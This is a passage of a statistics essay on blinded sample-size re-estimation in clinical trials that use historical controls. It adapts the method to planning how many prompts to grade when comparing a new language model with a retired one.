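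Li's experiments also support tying extra grading to the quantity of interest. They tested ways to detect a decline in quality using a cheap judge on every answer and an expensive judge on some. A rule that chose when to use the expensive judge from the cheap judge's scores needed 87% to 89% of the cost of using the expensive judge on every answer to detect the decline. A rule that used the expensive judge more often as evidence of a decline built up cost about a third as much, but on the faintest declines it did no better than a fixed budget of the same size.

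Even with a limit on the standard error, whether the estimate exceeds it depends on which features go into the weights. An irrelevant feature, like the app's header, could push the standard error over the limit. Dropping that feature from the weights is free and could avoid the expense of grading hundreds more answers.

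## How clinical trials resize a study without seeing outcomes

A trial's planned size depends on a guess about how much patients' outcomes will vary. If the guess is too low, the trial will probably miss a real effect, and the researchers won't find out until it is over. Blinded resizing lets them correct the guess partway through.

### Checking the variance partway through

For a trial with two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each is

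*n* = 2 × *z*² × *s*² / *D*².

*D* is the difference the trial should be able to detect, and *s*² is the variance of outcomes within each group. *z* is the sum of two normal quantiles, 1.96 for a two-sided type I error rate of 5% and 0.84 for 80% power, which gives 2.80. In the Alzheimer's example, *D* is 3.5 points and *s* is 13, so the formula gives 217 patients per group, close to the 220 that Kojima and colleagues planned for. If *s* turned out to be 15, the trial would need 289 patients per group, and its power with 217 would be only 68%.

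Partway through a blinded trial, the statisticians don't know who received which treatment, so they can't compute the variance within each group. *Blinded sample size re-estimation accounting for uncertainty in mid-trial estimation* (Maeda, Hattori and Friede, 2026) credits Gould and Shih with the usual solution, dating from 1992, of using the variance of all the outcomes together. This variance is slightly too large because any difference between the group averages adds to the spread. With groups of equal size, the excess is about a quarter of the squared difference. For a 3.5-point effect, that adds about 3 to a variance of 169, enough to require about four more patients per group. A later method subtracts the expected excess, but Maeda and colleagues report that leaving it in protects power better.

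Resizing a trial is less reliable when the review includes few patients. Maeda and colleagues mention trials in which researchers recalculated the size after only 12 or 22 patients. With 12 patients and normally distributed outcomes, the estimated variance can easily be a third of the true value or twice it, and the recommended size changes in proportion. Maeda and colleagues therefore use an upper confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate. The confidence level that achieves the target power depends on the number of patients reviewed but not on the unknown variance, so researchers can write it into the protocol before the trial starts.

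Adjusting for recorded covariates can reduce the size of an ordinary trial, since they explain part of the variation in outcomes. Kanata, Hagiwara and Oba (2025), in *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance*, applied this kind of adjustment to data from an HIV trial. They planned for 152 patients, reviewed the pooled data after 76 and set an upper limit of twice the original size. The required size fell to 98 when they adjusted for patients' initial immune cell counts and treatment history, but rose to 156 when they adjusted for treatment history alone. In a hybrid-control trial, covariates can increase the required size, because uneven weights make the old patients less informative.

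### Two rules for hybrid-control trials

In a 2026 paper in *Statistics in Medicine*, Kojima and colleagues simulated trials that assign two new patients to the treatment for every one assigned to the control. A random sample of historical controls then makes the control group as large as the treatment group. With 211 patients per group, about half of the controls are therefore historical.

Their first rule replaces the planned variance with a pooled outcome variance, calculated after weighting the patients. In outline, it is

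*n* = 2 × *z*² × *s*<sub>w</sub>² / *D*²,

where *s*<sub>w</sub>² is the weighted average of each outcome's squared distance from the weighted mean. Somebody has to see outcomes to compute this. Kojima and colleagues intend the rule for statisticians outside the trial team, such as members of an independent data monitoring committee, so that the team itself stays blinded.

The second rule needs no outcomes from the new trial. It keeps the planned variance and multiplies it by a factor that depends only on the weights. If the weights average 1, the rule is, in outline,

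*n* = 2 × *z*² × *s*² × (1 + variance of the weights) / *D*².

The factor in brackets equals the average squared weight, which survey statisticians call the design effect. *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) adapted it for planning observational studies, in which researchers compare treatments they didn't assign. To apply this rule, the statisticians need to know only each patient's covariates and whether the patient belongs to the old or new study.

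A rule based on weights alone ignores any link between the weights and the outcomes. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference of observational studies* (2025) shows that the design-effect formula gives too small a sample size if the covariates also predict the outcome. The formula omits a term that grows with ρ², a measure of that association. For two equal groups with fairly different covariates (a standard deviation of 1 in the log-odds of treatment) and a ρ² of 0.1, the correct size would be about 6% larger than the formula gives. This is a problem because researchers weight patients when they think the covariates predict the outcome.

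Kojima and colleagues found in simulations, however, that the second rule set the sample size too high. They aimed for 80% power and a two-sided type I error rate of 5%, and applied the rules when half of the planned patients had enrolled. The sample sizes in the table are per group.

| Old patients compared with new ones | Planned size | Size after weight-only rule | Power without resizing | Type I error rate without resizing |
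| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meant to match | 211 | 235 | 88% | 5.7% |
| Older, fewer men | 211 | 257 | 86% | 6.1% |
| Older, fewer men, more education, lower test scores | 215 | 269 | 84% | 6.4% |
| Younger, more men, less education, higher test scores | 215 | 259 | 89% | 5.4% |
| Same averages as the previous row, but less varied | 140 | 196 | 85% | 13.3% |

Power was above the 80% target in every scenario with the original sample size, and the weight-only rule raised it to between 90% and 93%. By the standard formula, about 170 to 190 patients per group would have been enough in the first four scenarios, fewer than the original plan and far fewer than the rule recommended. The simulations therefore show that the rule increases power, as any increase in sample size would, but they don't show that it can bring an underpowered trial up to its target.

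The rule also added 24 patients per group when the covariates were meant to match, probably mostly because of noise in the weights (see the previous section). By the same extrapolation, noise accounts for about 18 of the 46 extra patients in the second scenario. The rest of the increase is a response to the shift, but it was still more than the trial needed.

The sample sizes recommended by the outcome-variance rule changed much less. In the first four scenarios, the rule recommended about 209 to 211 patients per group when the treatment had no effect and about four more when it did, as expected, because a treatment effect raises the pooled variance. In the fifth scenario, outcomes varied less among the earlier patients than among the new ones, so the planned sample was too small. The rule raised it from 140 to about 175, and power rose from 85% to 90%.

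Neither rule corrected the type I error rate in the fifth scenario, which was 13.3% without resizing, 14.0% with the outcome-variance rule and 14.5% with the weight-only rule. Kojima and colleagues suggest that the model behind the weights could not adequately adjust for such large differences between the groups, and they advise researchers to consider not borrowing when covariates differ this much.

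That advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because comparing averages wouldn't have warned researchers of the problem. The old patients in the fourth and fifth scenarios have the same average age, education and test score and the same share of men. Only the spread differs, yet the error rate was 5.4% in the fourth scenario and over 13% in the fifth. It isn't clear why. The weights may have been wrong, since a logistic regression without squared terms can't fully correct a difference in spread. But the old patients' outcomes also varied less in the fifth scenario, which could have made the standard errors too small.

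Weighting did lower the type I error rate. In the fourth scenario, the rate was 12% to 13% when Kojima and colleagues resized the trial but analysed the pooled patients without weights.

#### The rules applied to the Alzheimer's trials

Kojima and colleagues then applied both rules to the two real Alzheimer's trials, with a planned size of 220 per group. They sorted the second trial's patients by order of enrolment and simulated a review at three points. At each review, they sampled enough historical controls to make the groups equal in size.

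| Share of new patients enrolled | New patients | Historical controls sampled | Size per group, outcome-variance rule | Size per group, weight-only rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 120 | 20 | 227 | 301 |
| 50% | 201 | 29 | 232 | 258 |
| 70% | 281 | 53 | 229 | 269 |

The weight-only rule increased the planned sample size by 17% to 37%, depending on the date of the review. But the two trials had similar patients. The historical controls were about two years older on average than the new trial's patients, with slightly less education and nearly the same initial test scores. If the covariates are roughly normal and independent, differences of this size imply an average squared weight of about 1.08, which would raise the planned sample size from 220 patients to about 237. The rest of the increase may come from differences that the averages don't show, or from noise.

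Noise is a likely explanation for the figure of 301, since that calculation used only 20 of the 169 historical controls, drawn at random, and a different 20 could have given a quite different answer. A trial that followed the rule at the first review would have aimed for 301 patients per group, at least 30 more than the rule would have given at either later review.

The weight-only rule also couldn't respond to the most worrying difference between these trials, the 4.4-point gap between their placebo groups' outcomes, because detecting it requires looking at outcomes. *Sample size reassessment in Bayesian hybrid clinical trials* (2025) proposes a design in which statisticians compare the outcomes of the historical and new controls at an interim analysis, using the Hellinger distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ). They use the result to decide how much to rely on the historical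 controls and how many more patients to recruit. The statisticians must know which new patients are controls, so the design gives up the blinding to check the most important assumption, that the two sets of controls have similar outcomes.

### When every control is historical

The trials that Hanada and Kojima study have no new controls to make up for weak historical data, so those data limit what the trials can achieve. An evaluator who grades only the new model and reuses the incumbent's old results faces the same limit.

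The estimated benefit is the average outcome of the *N* new patients minus the weighted average of the historical controls. Write *s*² for the variance of outcomes in the new group and *t*² for the variance of the weighted control average. If the two averages are independent, the variance of their difference is *s*²/*N* + *t*². To detect a difference *D* with the chosen power, the researchers need *D* to be *z* standard errors:

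*D* = *z* × √(*s*²/*N* + *t*²).

Squaring both sides and solving for *N* gives

*N* = *s*² / (*D*²/*z*² − *t*²).

The trial can reach its target power only if its total variance is at most *D*²/*z*². The historical controls contribute *t*² to that total, and the new patients contribute *s*²/*N*. Recruiting more patients reduces *s*²/*N* but not *t*². If *t*² is at least as large as *D*²/*z*², no number of new patients gives the target power.

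Hanada and Kojima illustrate the formula with two kinds of patient and 50 historical controls of each kind. The outcome variance is 1 and *D* is 0.5, so the total variance can be at most 0.0319. If the new patients are an even mix of the two kinds, *t*² is 0.0100 and the trial needs 46 patients. If 80% are of one kind, *t*² rises to 0.0136 and the trial needs 55. If we extend their example so that all the new patients are of one kind, only 50 of the historical controls are useful, *t*² is 0.0200, and the trial needs 85. With only 25 useful controls, *t*² would be 0.0400, which is above the limit on total variance, so no number of new patients would be enough.

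The limit is easier to check as an effective sample size. Roughly, *t*² is the variance of the control outcomes divided by the effective number of historical controls. In this example, the effective number of historical controls must be greater than 31, and a trial with only slightly more than that will need a very large number of new patients.

#### The procedure and its simulations

In a real trial, *t*² changes as patients enrol, because the weights change too. Hanada and Kojima update it at scheduled reviews:

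1. Before recruitment, fix *D*, the planned variance *s*², the type I error rate, the power, the dates of the reviews, and the smallest and largest permitted trial.
2. At each review, re-estimate the weights from the historical controls and the covariates of all the patients enrolled so far.
3. Recalculate *t*² and then *N*, and keep *N* within the permitted limits.
4. Stop recruiting if the trial already has *N* patients. Otherwise continue until it reaches *N* or the next review.
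5. Compare outcomes once, after recruitment ends.

*D* stays fixed, so researchers can't shrink the trial by deciding to look for a larger effect. A conservative version uses an upper confidence limit for *N* instead of the estimate.

Hanada and Kojima tested the procedure in simulations with one covariate. They planned for new patients who resembled the historical controls, then shifted the new patients' average covariate value by up to one standard deviation. The table gives results for the largest shift under the simplest of three models of how the covariate affects outcomes, and all the designs in the table use weights.

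| Historical controls | Design | Average number of new patients | Power | Type I error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | Fixed size | 34.0 | 74.7% | 5.4% |
| 500 | Resized | 41.3 | 81.0% | 5.1% |
| 500 | Resized, conservative | 45.5 | 83.2% | 5.1% |
| 150 | Fixed size | 40.4 | 67.8% | 5.8% |
| 150 | Resized | 73.8 | 79.2% | 5.6% |
| 150 | Resized, conservative | 85.2 | 81.1% | 5.7% |

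With 500 historical controls, about seven extra patients restored the power lost to the shift. With 150, the trial needed about 33 extra patients, which nearly doubled its size. The difference comes from the effective sample size. A shift of one standard deviation gives an average squared weight of about 2.7, so 500 historical controls have an effective sample size of about 184, and 150 have about 55. Putting these into the formula gives 38 and 73 new patients, close to the averages in the table.

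These results support resizing more strongly than those from the hybrid-control simulations, because here the fixed trials did fall short of 80% power. With 500 historical controls and no shift, the procedure also added almost no patients, raising the average from 34.0 to 34.1. The comparison somewhat favors this procedure, because its weights depended on one covariate and those in the hybrid-control trials depended on four. But the formula also helps, because it adds patients only to offset *t*², which was a small part of the total variance when there were 500 historical controls and no shift.

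With 150 historical controls, the final size averaged 74 patients across simulated trials, with a standard deviation of about 34, so a research team couldn't budget for the average alone. Most of this variation was already present in fixed-size trials that Hanada and Kojima planned with a reference sample from the correct, shifted population.

As in the hybrid-control trials, weighting did more than resizing to prevent false positives. Without weights, the same shift gave a type I error rate of 21% in the simplest model and 57% in the worst of the three models.

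#### The same Alzheimer's data, with a different answer

Hanada and Kojima used the same two Alzheimer's trials as Kojima and colleagues, but ignored the second trial's placebo group. They had complete records for 138 historical controls and 232 treated patients. They aimed to detect a difference of 6 points and capped recruitment at 232. The weights depended on age, sex, education and score on the initial mental test.

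| Patients enrolled at review | *t*² | Target size | Target size, conservative version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3.86 | 232 (the cap) | 232 (the cap) |
| 40 | 2.56 | 84 | 95 |
| 60 | 1.94 | 64 | 71 |

With *D* at 6, the total variance can be at most 36 / 7.85, or about 4.59. At the first review, the historical controls accounted for 3.86 of that, and the formula gave a sample size slightly above the cap. The trial therefore continued to the second review, where the target fell to 84, and then to the third, where it fell to 64. Recruitment stopped at 64 patients, or at 71 under the conservative version.

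The early values of *t*² were high mostly because there were so few new patients. Their covariates define the population that the weights must match, and 20 patients describe that population poorly. When Hanada and Kojima used the covariates of all 232 treated patients, *t*² was only 1.11 and the trial needed 49 patients, the same as without weighting. When they based the weights on sex and education alone, *t*² was about 1.2 from the first review onward, and the trial stopped at 51 patients.

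Because this trial reviewed its sample size repeatedly, it was not locked into its early estimate. The weight-only rule of Kojima and colleagues also recommended its largest sample size at the earliest review, but their procedure resizes a trial only once. A team that can review only once should wait until it has enough covariate records for stable weights. A team can also lower a recruitment target before reaching it. For example, after enrolling 40 of a planned 232 patients, it can still stop at 64.

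The result depended heavily on the choice of a 6-point difference. Kojima and colleagues wanted to detect 3.5 points, which reduces the allowable total variance to 1.56. At the third review, *t*² was 1.94, so the formula would have had no solution, and even an unlimited number of new patients would have given only about 71% power. With the *t*² of 1.11 from all 232 records, the formula would have given about 370 patients. Detecting a 3.5-point difference requires an effective sample size of more than 100 historical controls, and only 138 were available before weighting.

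A sensible protocol therefore specifies what the team will do if the formula has no solution. Hanada and Kojima recommend deciding this in advance, since a cap on recruitment can also prevent a trial from reaching its target power. The team could, for example, find more historical controls, accept lower power, look only for a larger effect, or add randomized controls.

### Why hiding outcomes does not guarantee the error rate

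The FDA's guidance on adaptive designs says that blinded resizing has little or no effect on the type I error rate when researchers specify it adequately in advance, but that it can inflate the rate in trials meant to show that a treatment is equivalent to another or not much worse. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* calls the effect usually negligible if the review includes a relatively large number of patients. According to RAPS's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors*, an international guideline on adaptive trials calls for stricter safeguards when a team resizes a trial using unblinded results.

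A team can learn almost nothing from the pooled variance about which group is ahead. If the team knew, it could stop early whenever chance favoured the new treatment and recruit more patients whenever chance went against it. This would produce many false positives, even if each analysis looked standard.

Other blinded data can reveal which treatment is doing better. Suppose the new drug lowers heart rate but has no effect on the disease. Anyone who sees the pooled heart rates can guess which patients are taking the drug, then compare the disease outcomes of the two guessed groups. Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr (2015), in *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment*, calculated that using such comparisons to resize a trial could raise the type I error rate from 2.5% to as much as 6.2%, the same as if the team had seen the treatment labels.

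That figure assumes a team that always chooses the most misleading sample size, can recruit without limit, and has a second measurement perfectly correlated with the main outcome. Żebrowska and colleagues conclude that the standard methods control the error rate only if the rule is binding, planned in advance and fully algorithmic. The FDA's guidance also recommends specifying the exact rule beforehand, partly because doing so reassures outsiders that nobody adjusted the size after learning the results.

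Blinding is easier to break when every control is historical. Each new patient receives the treatment, so there are no group labels to hide. Because the historical outcomes are already known, anyone who sees even the average outcome of the new patients can work out whether the treatment is doing better than the control. Even a pooled-variance rule would therefore be risky unless someone independent ran it. Hanada and Kojima's procedure avoids this risk by using no new outcomes.

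Hanada and Kojima state that hiding the new patients' outcomes doesn't by itself control the type I error rate, because the historical outcomes affect both the sample size and the final comparison, and the new patients' covariates may predict their outcomes. The proof also requires the final test to have close to the intended error rate at every size at which the trial might stop, given the historical data and covariates that the rule has used.

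This condition is demanding, because a historical control group's average can be wrong by chance. In the simulated trial with an effective sample size of 55 historical controls and 73 new patients, a rough calculation gives a false positive rate of 0.3% if the historical average is exactly right, and about 25% if it is wrong by two of its own standard errors. The 5% error rate is an average over all the historical groups the researchers might have had, but they have only one. Adding new patients makes the result depend even more on that group. If the historical average were wrong by two standard errors, the false positive rate would approach 100% as the number of new patients grew.

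The theorem limits the type I error rate to 5% plus the average amount by which the test's error rate, given the historical data and covariates, exceeds 5%. In this example that average is nearly 3 percentage points, so the theorem allows an error rate of almost 8%. In simulations with 150 historical controls, the rates were much lower, at 5.5% to 5.7% after the largest shift. Fixed-size trials had similarly inflated rates, so resizing was probably not the main cause. Hanada and Kojima suggest that the small historical sample caused the inflation.

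In those simulations, the new patients' outcomes did not depend on their covariates, so the covariates that determined the sample size carried no information about those outcomes. In most real trials they would carry some, which is one way a blinded rule could go wrong. Hanada and Kojima list this case as further work.

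## Writing a blinded resizing rule for an AI evaluation

Suppose the company in the three-category example has retired its old model and wants to know whether the replacement is better on deployment requests. It plans to grade the new model's answers to fresh requests and compare the score with the old model's results, reweighted to the deployment mix. Those old results are its only controls, so it can adapt the procedure Hanada and Kojima designed for trials whose controls are all historical.

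No published AI evaluation seems to have used blinded resizing based on covariates. The protocol below is adapted from clinical trials and is therefore untested on a real AI evaluation.

Some medical studies come close to a blinded resizing rule for an AI evaluation. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose reusing patients from a trial of an older risk model if the new model also flags them as high-risk. In a simulated trial of breast cancer screening, this cut enrolment from 20,392 patients to about 10,900. But they calculate the size before recruitment starts and don't revise it. *Sample size recalculation based on the prevalence in a randomized test-treatment study* describes a rule that revises the size partway through, using the share of patients found to have the disease, without revealing which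 diagnostic test each patient received. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* describes another blinded rule for comparing two tests, which did not raise the type I error rate in simulations. Either rule might suit an evaluation of an AI system that reads scans.

### The protocol

The company should settle the following before anyone grades the new model's answers.

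1. Choose the smallest difference worth detecting. If a 5-point improvement wouldn't repay the cost of switching models but an 8-point one would, use 8 points, and don't change it later.
2. List the features that go into the weights, how to label them, and how to compute the weights. With three categories this is simple counting. With a classifier, fix its settings too.
3. Set the dates on which to recalculate the sample size.
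4. Set a minimum and a maximum number of prompts.
5. Decide what to do if the formula asks for more than the maximum or has no solution. Hanada and Kojima stop at the maximum and don't claim to have reached the target power. The company could also grade more of the old model's answers, or look only for a larger difference.
6. Write the code for the final test and run it on made-up grades. It should make one comparison, at the end, and it should specify how to count refusals and timeouts.
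7. Name the people who may see grades, and the date from which they may see them.

The third item is easier for an evaluator than for a trial statistician, who must infer the new mix from the few patients who have enrolled. If the company did the same with its first 100 sampled prompts, its estimate of the share of non-English requests would typically be off by about 5 points, enough to move the recommended size in the example below from 464 to anywhere between about 420 and 530. But the company can also estimate the share from its logs, and with 10,000 logged requests this error almost disappears.

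If the company can wait until the deployment period ends, it needs only one review. It counts the prompts in each category of the full log, calculates the sample size, draws that many prompts at random and grades the answers. Earlier reviews mainly help it book graders.

### Hiding grades that could arrive at once

In the Alzheimer's trials, researchers knew a patient's age and education at enrolment but had to wait 18 months for the outcome, so they could resize a trial before most of the outcomes existed. A language model answers in seconds, an automated judge can grade the answer a few seconds later, and many evaluation tools show a running score. The evaluator therefore has to impose a delay between collecting the inputs and seeing the scores.

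The safest way to keep the resizing blinded is to run the new model on the sampled prompts only after the sample size is final, so that there are no grades to leak before then.

If grading has to start earlier, perhaps because experts are available only in May, the company should separate the roles. One person sees the prompts' categories and runs the sizing code. The graders see answers without model names. Someone else stores the grades and releases them only after the last prompt is graded. This also guards against what Maeda and colleagues call operational bias, which arises when people running a study learn how it is going. For example, a team that knew its new model was behind might start finding faults in the rubric.

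*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar separation in a trial of an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease. An outside firm locked the software and held its results in escrow until the data were final. The protocol also included a covariate rule. To find enough people with the disease, a statistician could shift recruitment towards patients with high blood sugar, without seeing the system's outputs or the patients' disease grades. Of the 819 participants in the main analysis, 319 came from this targeted recruitment. The researchers then corrected for the changed mix, which raised their estimate of how often the system cleared patients without significant disease from 89.5% to 90.7%. The rule changed who joined the trial, but the paper doesn't report any change to the planned number of participants.

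Hiding the grades isn't enough if the people choosing the sample size can guess them. Suppose the reviewers know from earlier testing that the new model nearly always fails on scanned tables. They read the first 300 prompts and find 40 scanned tables, where they expected 25. If the model gets about 75% of other prompts right, the 15 extra tables have lowered its score by nearly 4 points. Without seeing a grade, the reviewers could then argue for a larger sample and stop once tables had become less common, when they would expect the score to be higher.

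Leaking language would matter less in this example, because the final analysis adjusts both models' scores to the same language mix. Leaks are more serious when they reveal features that predict success but aren't in the weights. The person running the sizing code should therefore see category counts but not prompts.

Other records can also reveal the grades. Timeouts and failed tool calls often mean wrong answers, and deployment logs may contain users' ratings. A "difficulty" label reveals the grade too if someone assigned it by checking whether the new model succeeded.

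### How many prompts to grade

The formula from the previous section is

*N* = *s*² / (*D*²/*z*² − *t*²).

Here *N* is the number of new prompts, *D* is the difference to detect, and *s*² is the planned variance of the new model's grades. The company sets *s*² to 0.22, roughly the variance for a model that succeeds two-thirds of the time. For 80% power and a two-sided type I error rate of 5%, *z*² is 7.85. *t*² is the variance of the old model's reweighted score, which the company calculates from the old grades and the deployment mix.

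For an 8-point difference after the shift, this gives

*N* = 0.22 / (0.0008154 − 0.0003415) = 464.

| Old non-English results | Deployment mix (short coding / long coding / non-English) | *t*² | New prompts to detect 8 points | New prompts to detect 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60 / 30 / 10 (no shift) | 0.000141 | 326 | 1,240 |
| 100 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 0.000342 | 464 | No number is enough |
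| 300 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 0.000198 | 356 | 1,820 |

If the company had assumed no shift and used only 326 prompts, the evaluation's power to detect an 8-point difference would have fallen to about 71%.

After the shift, the evaluation can't reliably detect a 5-point difference because the old model's score is too uncertain. Grading 2,000 new prompts would give 65% power, and grading an unlimited number would give only 77%. Without this calculation, a company could easily spend its whole budget on new grades that barely help.

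The number of prompts needed also depends on the planning variance. With 0.25, the largest variance that right-or-wrong grades can have, the 8-point comparison would need 528 prompts. A cautious company could plan with 0.25 to avoid guessing the new model's success rate.

### Grading more of the old model's answers

An evaluator can sometimes add data to an old evaluation by grading more of the old model's answers, if someone kept them but graded only some. Clinical researchers can't recruit more patients into a study that ended years ago.

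The company should look first at the non-English category, which has only 100 old results but makes up 30% of deployment. Raising it to 300 results cuts each result's weight from 3 to 1.2. Detecting the 8-point difference then takes about 356 new prompts, and the 5-point difference becomes detectable with about 1,820, as the last row of the table shows.

But grading the old answers also costs money. For the 8-point comparison, 200 extra old grades save only 108 new ones, so the total rises from 464 to 556. The cheapest plan, adding about 30 old non-English grades, only lowers the total to 450, which is hardly worth the trouble.

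The 5-point comparison needs old grades, but 200 isn't the best number. The plan in the table takes about 2,020 new and extra old grades. The company could instead grade about 285 more non-English answers, 180 more long coding answers and 1,230 new prompts, for a total of about 1,695.

To find this kind of split, compare how much one more grade would reduce the variance in each place. For an old category, the reduction is roughly

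(deployment share)² × success rate × (1 − success rate) / (number of old results)².

One more grade for the new model reduces the variance by about *s*²/*N*². After the shift, with 464 new prompts, one more old non-English grade reduces the variance about twice as much as one more new grade, but that advantage disappears after about 30 extra old non-English grades. If old and new answers cost different amounts to grade, the comparison should use each reduction divided by the cost of that grade.

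The company should select the extra old answers at random from those produced by the same model version, and the current grader should mark them once it has passed the check against the original marks. The company should also use this calculation to choose which categories get extra answers. If it added old results only where the old model's score looked suspiciously high, it would tend to lower that score and favour the replacement.

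### Planning for the worst mix

A simpler alternative is to list the deployment mixes that seem plausible, calculate the sample size each one requires, and use the largest. The company then doesn't need reviews or a resizing rule, and it knows its budget in advance.

Hanada and Kojima also simulated planning for the worst case. With 150 historical controls and no shift, it needed 69 new patients on average, while resizing needed 41. After the largest shift, the two methods needed about 73 and 74 and had similar power. The worst-case plan therefore has little advantage beyond a predictable budget.

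It also fails if the list is too optimistic. Suppose the company commits to 464 prompts, but non-English requests rise to 50% of deployment, with 20% short coding tasks and 30% long ones. It would then need about 1,500 prompts, and its power with 464 would be about 66%. A company that already has the logs has no reason to guess the mix. One that must request a budget months before it has them could use the worst plausible case to set its maximum, then calculate the final number with the formula.

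### Choosing which prompts to grade

The company can also reduce the number of new grades by fixing the mix of prompts, which it has so far left to chance by drawing them at random. It could draw exactly 30% short coding tasks, 40% long ones and 30% non-English ones. If the new model's success rates vary between categories as much as the old model's, this lowers the variance from 0.22 to 0.183 and the required number of grades from 464 to about 386.

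Neyman allocation takes more prompts from categories where grades vary most, then weights the category scores by their deployment shares. In this example, it would reduce the number of prompts only from 386 to 373, so most of the gain comes from fixing the category shares.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, create the categories automatically by running a smaller model ten times on each prompt and grouping prompts by how much its answers differ in meaning. They then take a random sample from each group, sampling somewhat more heavily where the smaller model is less consistent. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer grades than uniform random sampling for the same precision. Apart from rounding, their formula limits any group's sampling rate to 1.67 times that of any other, so the method stays fairly close to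 proportional sampling. The method also suits a blinded evaluation because the choice of prompts doesn't depend on the new model's answers.

Other methods pick individual prompts and correct for the selection with weights. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such a method gives accurate estimates, and adds a running estimate of how well it is working. But when Liu and colleagues adapted the method to models that write out their answers, it did no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this result to the weights. If the smaller model is confident about a prompt that the larger one finds hard, the prompt is unlikely to be chosen and gets a huge weight when it is.

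The largest savings come from methods that use other models' results. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, predict which questions will be informative and update their selection as grades come in. They report matching the precision of uniform sampling with up to five times fewer questions. But the predictions rely on earlier models' grades on the same questions, which a company won't have for fresh deployment prompts. The evaluator also has to look at grades during the evaluation.

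*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses results from 102 earlier models to match question difficulty to the model under test. On one benchmark, this gave less noisy and more predictive results with fifty times fewer questions. But the score measures ability on a scale based on question difficulty, which is useful for tracking a model during training but isn't the share of customers' requests that the model gets right.

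### Methods that permit looking at grades

With a blinded evaluation, the company has to grade all 464 prompts before it can find out that a new model is hopeless. Checking the results along the way would avoid this, but repeating an ordinary significance test causes false alarms, as it does in drift monitoring. If the company tested at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, it would wrongly declare a difference between two equally good models about 14% of the time.

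Group sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. For five looks, a common version raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.41. The maximum sample is then about 23% larger than a single test would need, but the evaluation can often stop early.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, tried this on stored results from models that answer questions about images, comparing 1,000 pairs from the 50 best models. The test usually needed at most 40% of the benchmark when two models were more than 2 points apart, and typically all of it when they were less than 1.2 points apart. In a simulated decision about replacing a deployed model, the rule stopped testing once a 2-point improvement was either established or unlikely, and used 63% of the examples on average.

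Confidence sequences go further and let the evaluator check the results after every grade. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built confidence sequences for a method that chooses questions as it goes. On some of their synthetic datasets, uniform sampling gave narrower intervals than the adaptive rules for choosing questions.

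In *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, Kuang and Xia (2026) give several models the same questions and use a betting game like the one for detecting shifts. With two models, the evaluator bets on the difference between their grades on the next question. In tests on six benchmarks, each with 15 models, their method found the top five with 41% to 47% fewer questions than an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. It can also save money by not running models whose position is already clear.

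In the earlier paired example, the new model alone succeeded on 9% of prompts and the old model alone on 5%. A fixed-size test needs about 680 prompts to detect this 4-point gap with 80% power. A two-sided betting test would need roughly 640 on average if the evaluator knew the best stake in advance, and more if they had to learn it. So the betting test saves few or no prompts on average when the gap is as expected. But if the new model alone had succeeded on 13% of prompts, the betting test would have stopped after about 200.

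These comparisons assume that both models can still be run. If the old model has been retired, looking at the new grades doesn't make its score more certain. The company could build a 97.5% interval for the old model's reweighted score and a 97.5% confidence sequence for the new model's score, and declare a difference once they no longer overlap. The old model's interval would extend about 4.1 points on either side of its score. If the new model is 8 points better, even an ordinary 97.5% interval for its score would need about 740 grades to have a 50% chance of not overlapping the old model's, and a confidence sequence would need more because it is wider. The blinded plan has an 80% chance of detecting the same difference with 464 grades.

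If the company can still run both models, it should test them on the same items and use a statistical test that allows it to look at the results before the evaluation ends. If only old results are available, blinded resizing looks like the better choice.

### Prompts that come in clusters

All the sample sizes so far assume independent grades. Prompts from one customer or one conversation tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them tell the company less than ten unrelated prompts would. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

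1 + (prompts per cluster − 1) × correlation between grades within a cluster.

With five prompts per customer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. Applying it to the new prompts alone raises the required number from 464 to about 835. If the old results are clustered to the same degree, *t*² also grows by a factor of 1.8, and the company needs about 1,970 prompts. It is easy to check the new sample for clusters and forget the old one.

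Sampling fewer prompts from more customers greatly reduces the factor, to 1.2 with two prompts per customer. The weights still have to match the original target. If the company wants to count every request equally, it can't take one prompt per customer and then weight the customers equally.

Clusters also affect methods that allow looking at grades. Arviv and colleagues assume that observations are independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models that read images understand price charts, places one bet on each whole episode of related items, and explains that shuffling the items doesn't remove the dependence between them. A company could similarly place one bet per customer, using that customer's average grade.

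### Simulating the whole procedure

The formula leaves out several things that could go wrong, such as labelling errors, unstable weights and a maximum that cuts the sample short. The company can test them together before grading any new answers:

1. Treat the old success rates and the logged deployment mix as the truth, and give the new model the same success rates as the old one.
2. Generate a new set of old results and a stream of deployment prompts with grades, including any clusters.
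3. Run the actual code on them, from labelling to the final test, with the real review dates and limits.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The share of runs that find a difference is the type I error rate.
5. Repeat with the new model 8 points better to find the power.

The second step should generate a fresh set of old-model grades in each run, because the company's 1,000 old grades are only one sample of what the old model could have scored. Reusing them in every run would hide most of the uncertainty in *t*².

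With 10,000 runs, chance typically moves an estimated error rate of 5% by about 0.2 percentage points and an estimated power of 80% by about 0.4. The company should also try mixes it doesn't expect, and let both models' success rates vary by category, as they almost certainly do for real prompts.

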